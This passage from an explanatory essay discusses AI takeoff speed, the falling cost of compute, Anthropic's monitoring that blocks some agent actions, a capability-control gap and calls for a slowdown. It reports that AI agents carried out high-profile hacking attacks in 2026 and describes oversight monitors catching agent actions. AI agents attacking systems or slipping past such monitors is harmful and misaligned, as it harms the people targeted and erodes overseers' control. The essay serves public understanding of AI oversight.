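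The reply has become less convincing as AI has become more general. It worked well for Deep Blue because sceptics could point to everything else the program couldn't do. Now a single model can do mathematics, write software and forecast events, so it is harder to argue that each success is a trick that works only on that test. Sceptics can still point to real failures, such as the freelance projects. Their case is stronger if they name the decisive test before AI is close to passing it, as Hassabis has done, than if they name it only after AI has passed the previous one.

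### A series of changes

Perhaps no single date matters as much as these disputes suggest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, questions the idea that human-level AI will transform society in one step. It suggests that a series of transformations in different areas of science and technology may be a better picture if AI progress keeps accelerating. It also uses a different endpoint, comparing a superintelligence with large organisations of people, whereas Lifland compares it with the best individual human.

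One reason to expect a series is that an ability becomes useful at different times in different places as it gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand in ten. Suppose a new AI can do every task in an office for $400 each. It is immediately worth using for tasks that cost $500 when a person does them, a year later for those that cost $100, and a year after that for those that cost $25. The office therefore changes over two years, even though the AI could do every task from the start.

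This argument would hold even if the best models stopped improving. It doesn't exclude a hard takeoff, because one change in the series could be much larger than the others. The DeepMind report doesn't rule out continued acceleration, but it also says that progress may level off near human level.

### Warning without an alarm

The main reason given for thinking a gradual passage is safer is that people can learn from weaker systems before they have to deal with stronger ones. This already happens to some extent. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and its monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of their actions. The agents took more than a billion actions that month, so the company has over 20,000 blocked actions it can study. Mint also reports that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further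 automated review, and that people see about 50 of them.

How much developers learn depends on the time and effort they put in. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work. The models also change quickly. By the time METR published its review of the July models, Anthropic had finished training two newer ones, judging by the dates in The Indian Express. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it. The gap can widen even during a smooth takeoff if control improves more slowly than AI does. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

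In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky predicts that AGI will have no equivalent of a fire alarm, and that respectable people will still be calling it distant when it is close. He draws on a 1960s psychology experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where people were filling in forms. Of those who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky argues that people mostly know smoke means fire but don't want to look foolish by reacting first. An alarm lets everybody leave without embarrassment, because each person knows the others have heard it too.

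Yudkowsky expects a hard takeoff, but his argument also applies to a smooth one. If each model is only modestly better than the last, no release is an obvious moment to act, and anyone who calls for action will probably be told that the previous model was harmless.

Events in 2026 partly contradict him. After several AI agents carried out high-profile hacking attacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called publicly for all leading laboratories to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. METR's report on Anthropic then led several forecasters to expect superhuman AI much sooner. People do respond to gradual evidence, especially when it includes actual damage. But they didn't all respond the same way, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed a slowdown.

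Both arguments may be right about different kinds of response. Engineers can study a weaker model's failures and fix them without anyone else's agreement, so a gradual passage helps them if each stage lasts long enough. A treaty or an industry-wide pause needs many people to decide at about the same time that it is time to act, and a gradual passage makes that harder. When Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold, it said so in the second amendment to a share prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.
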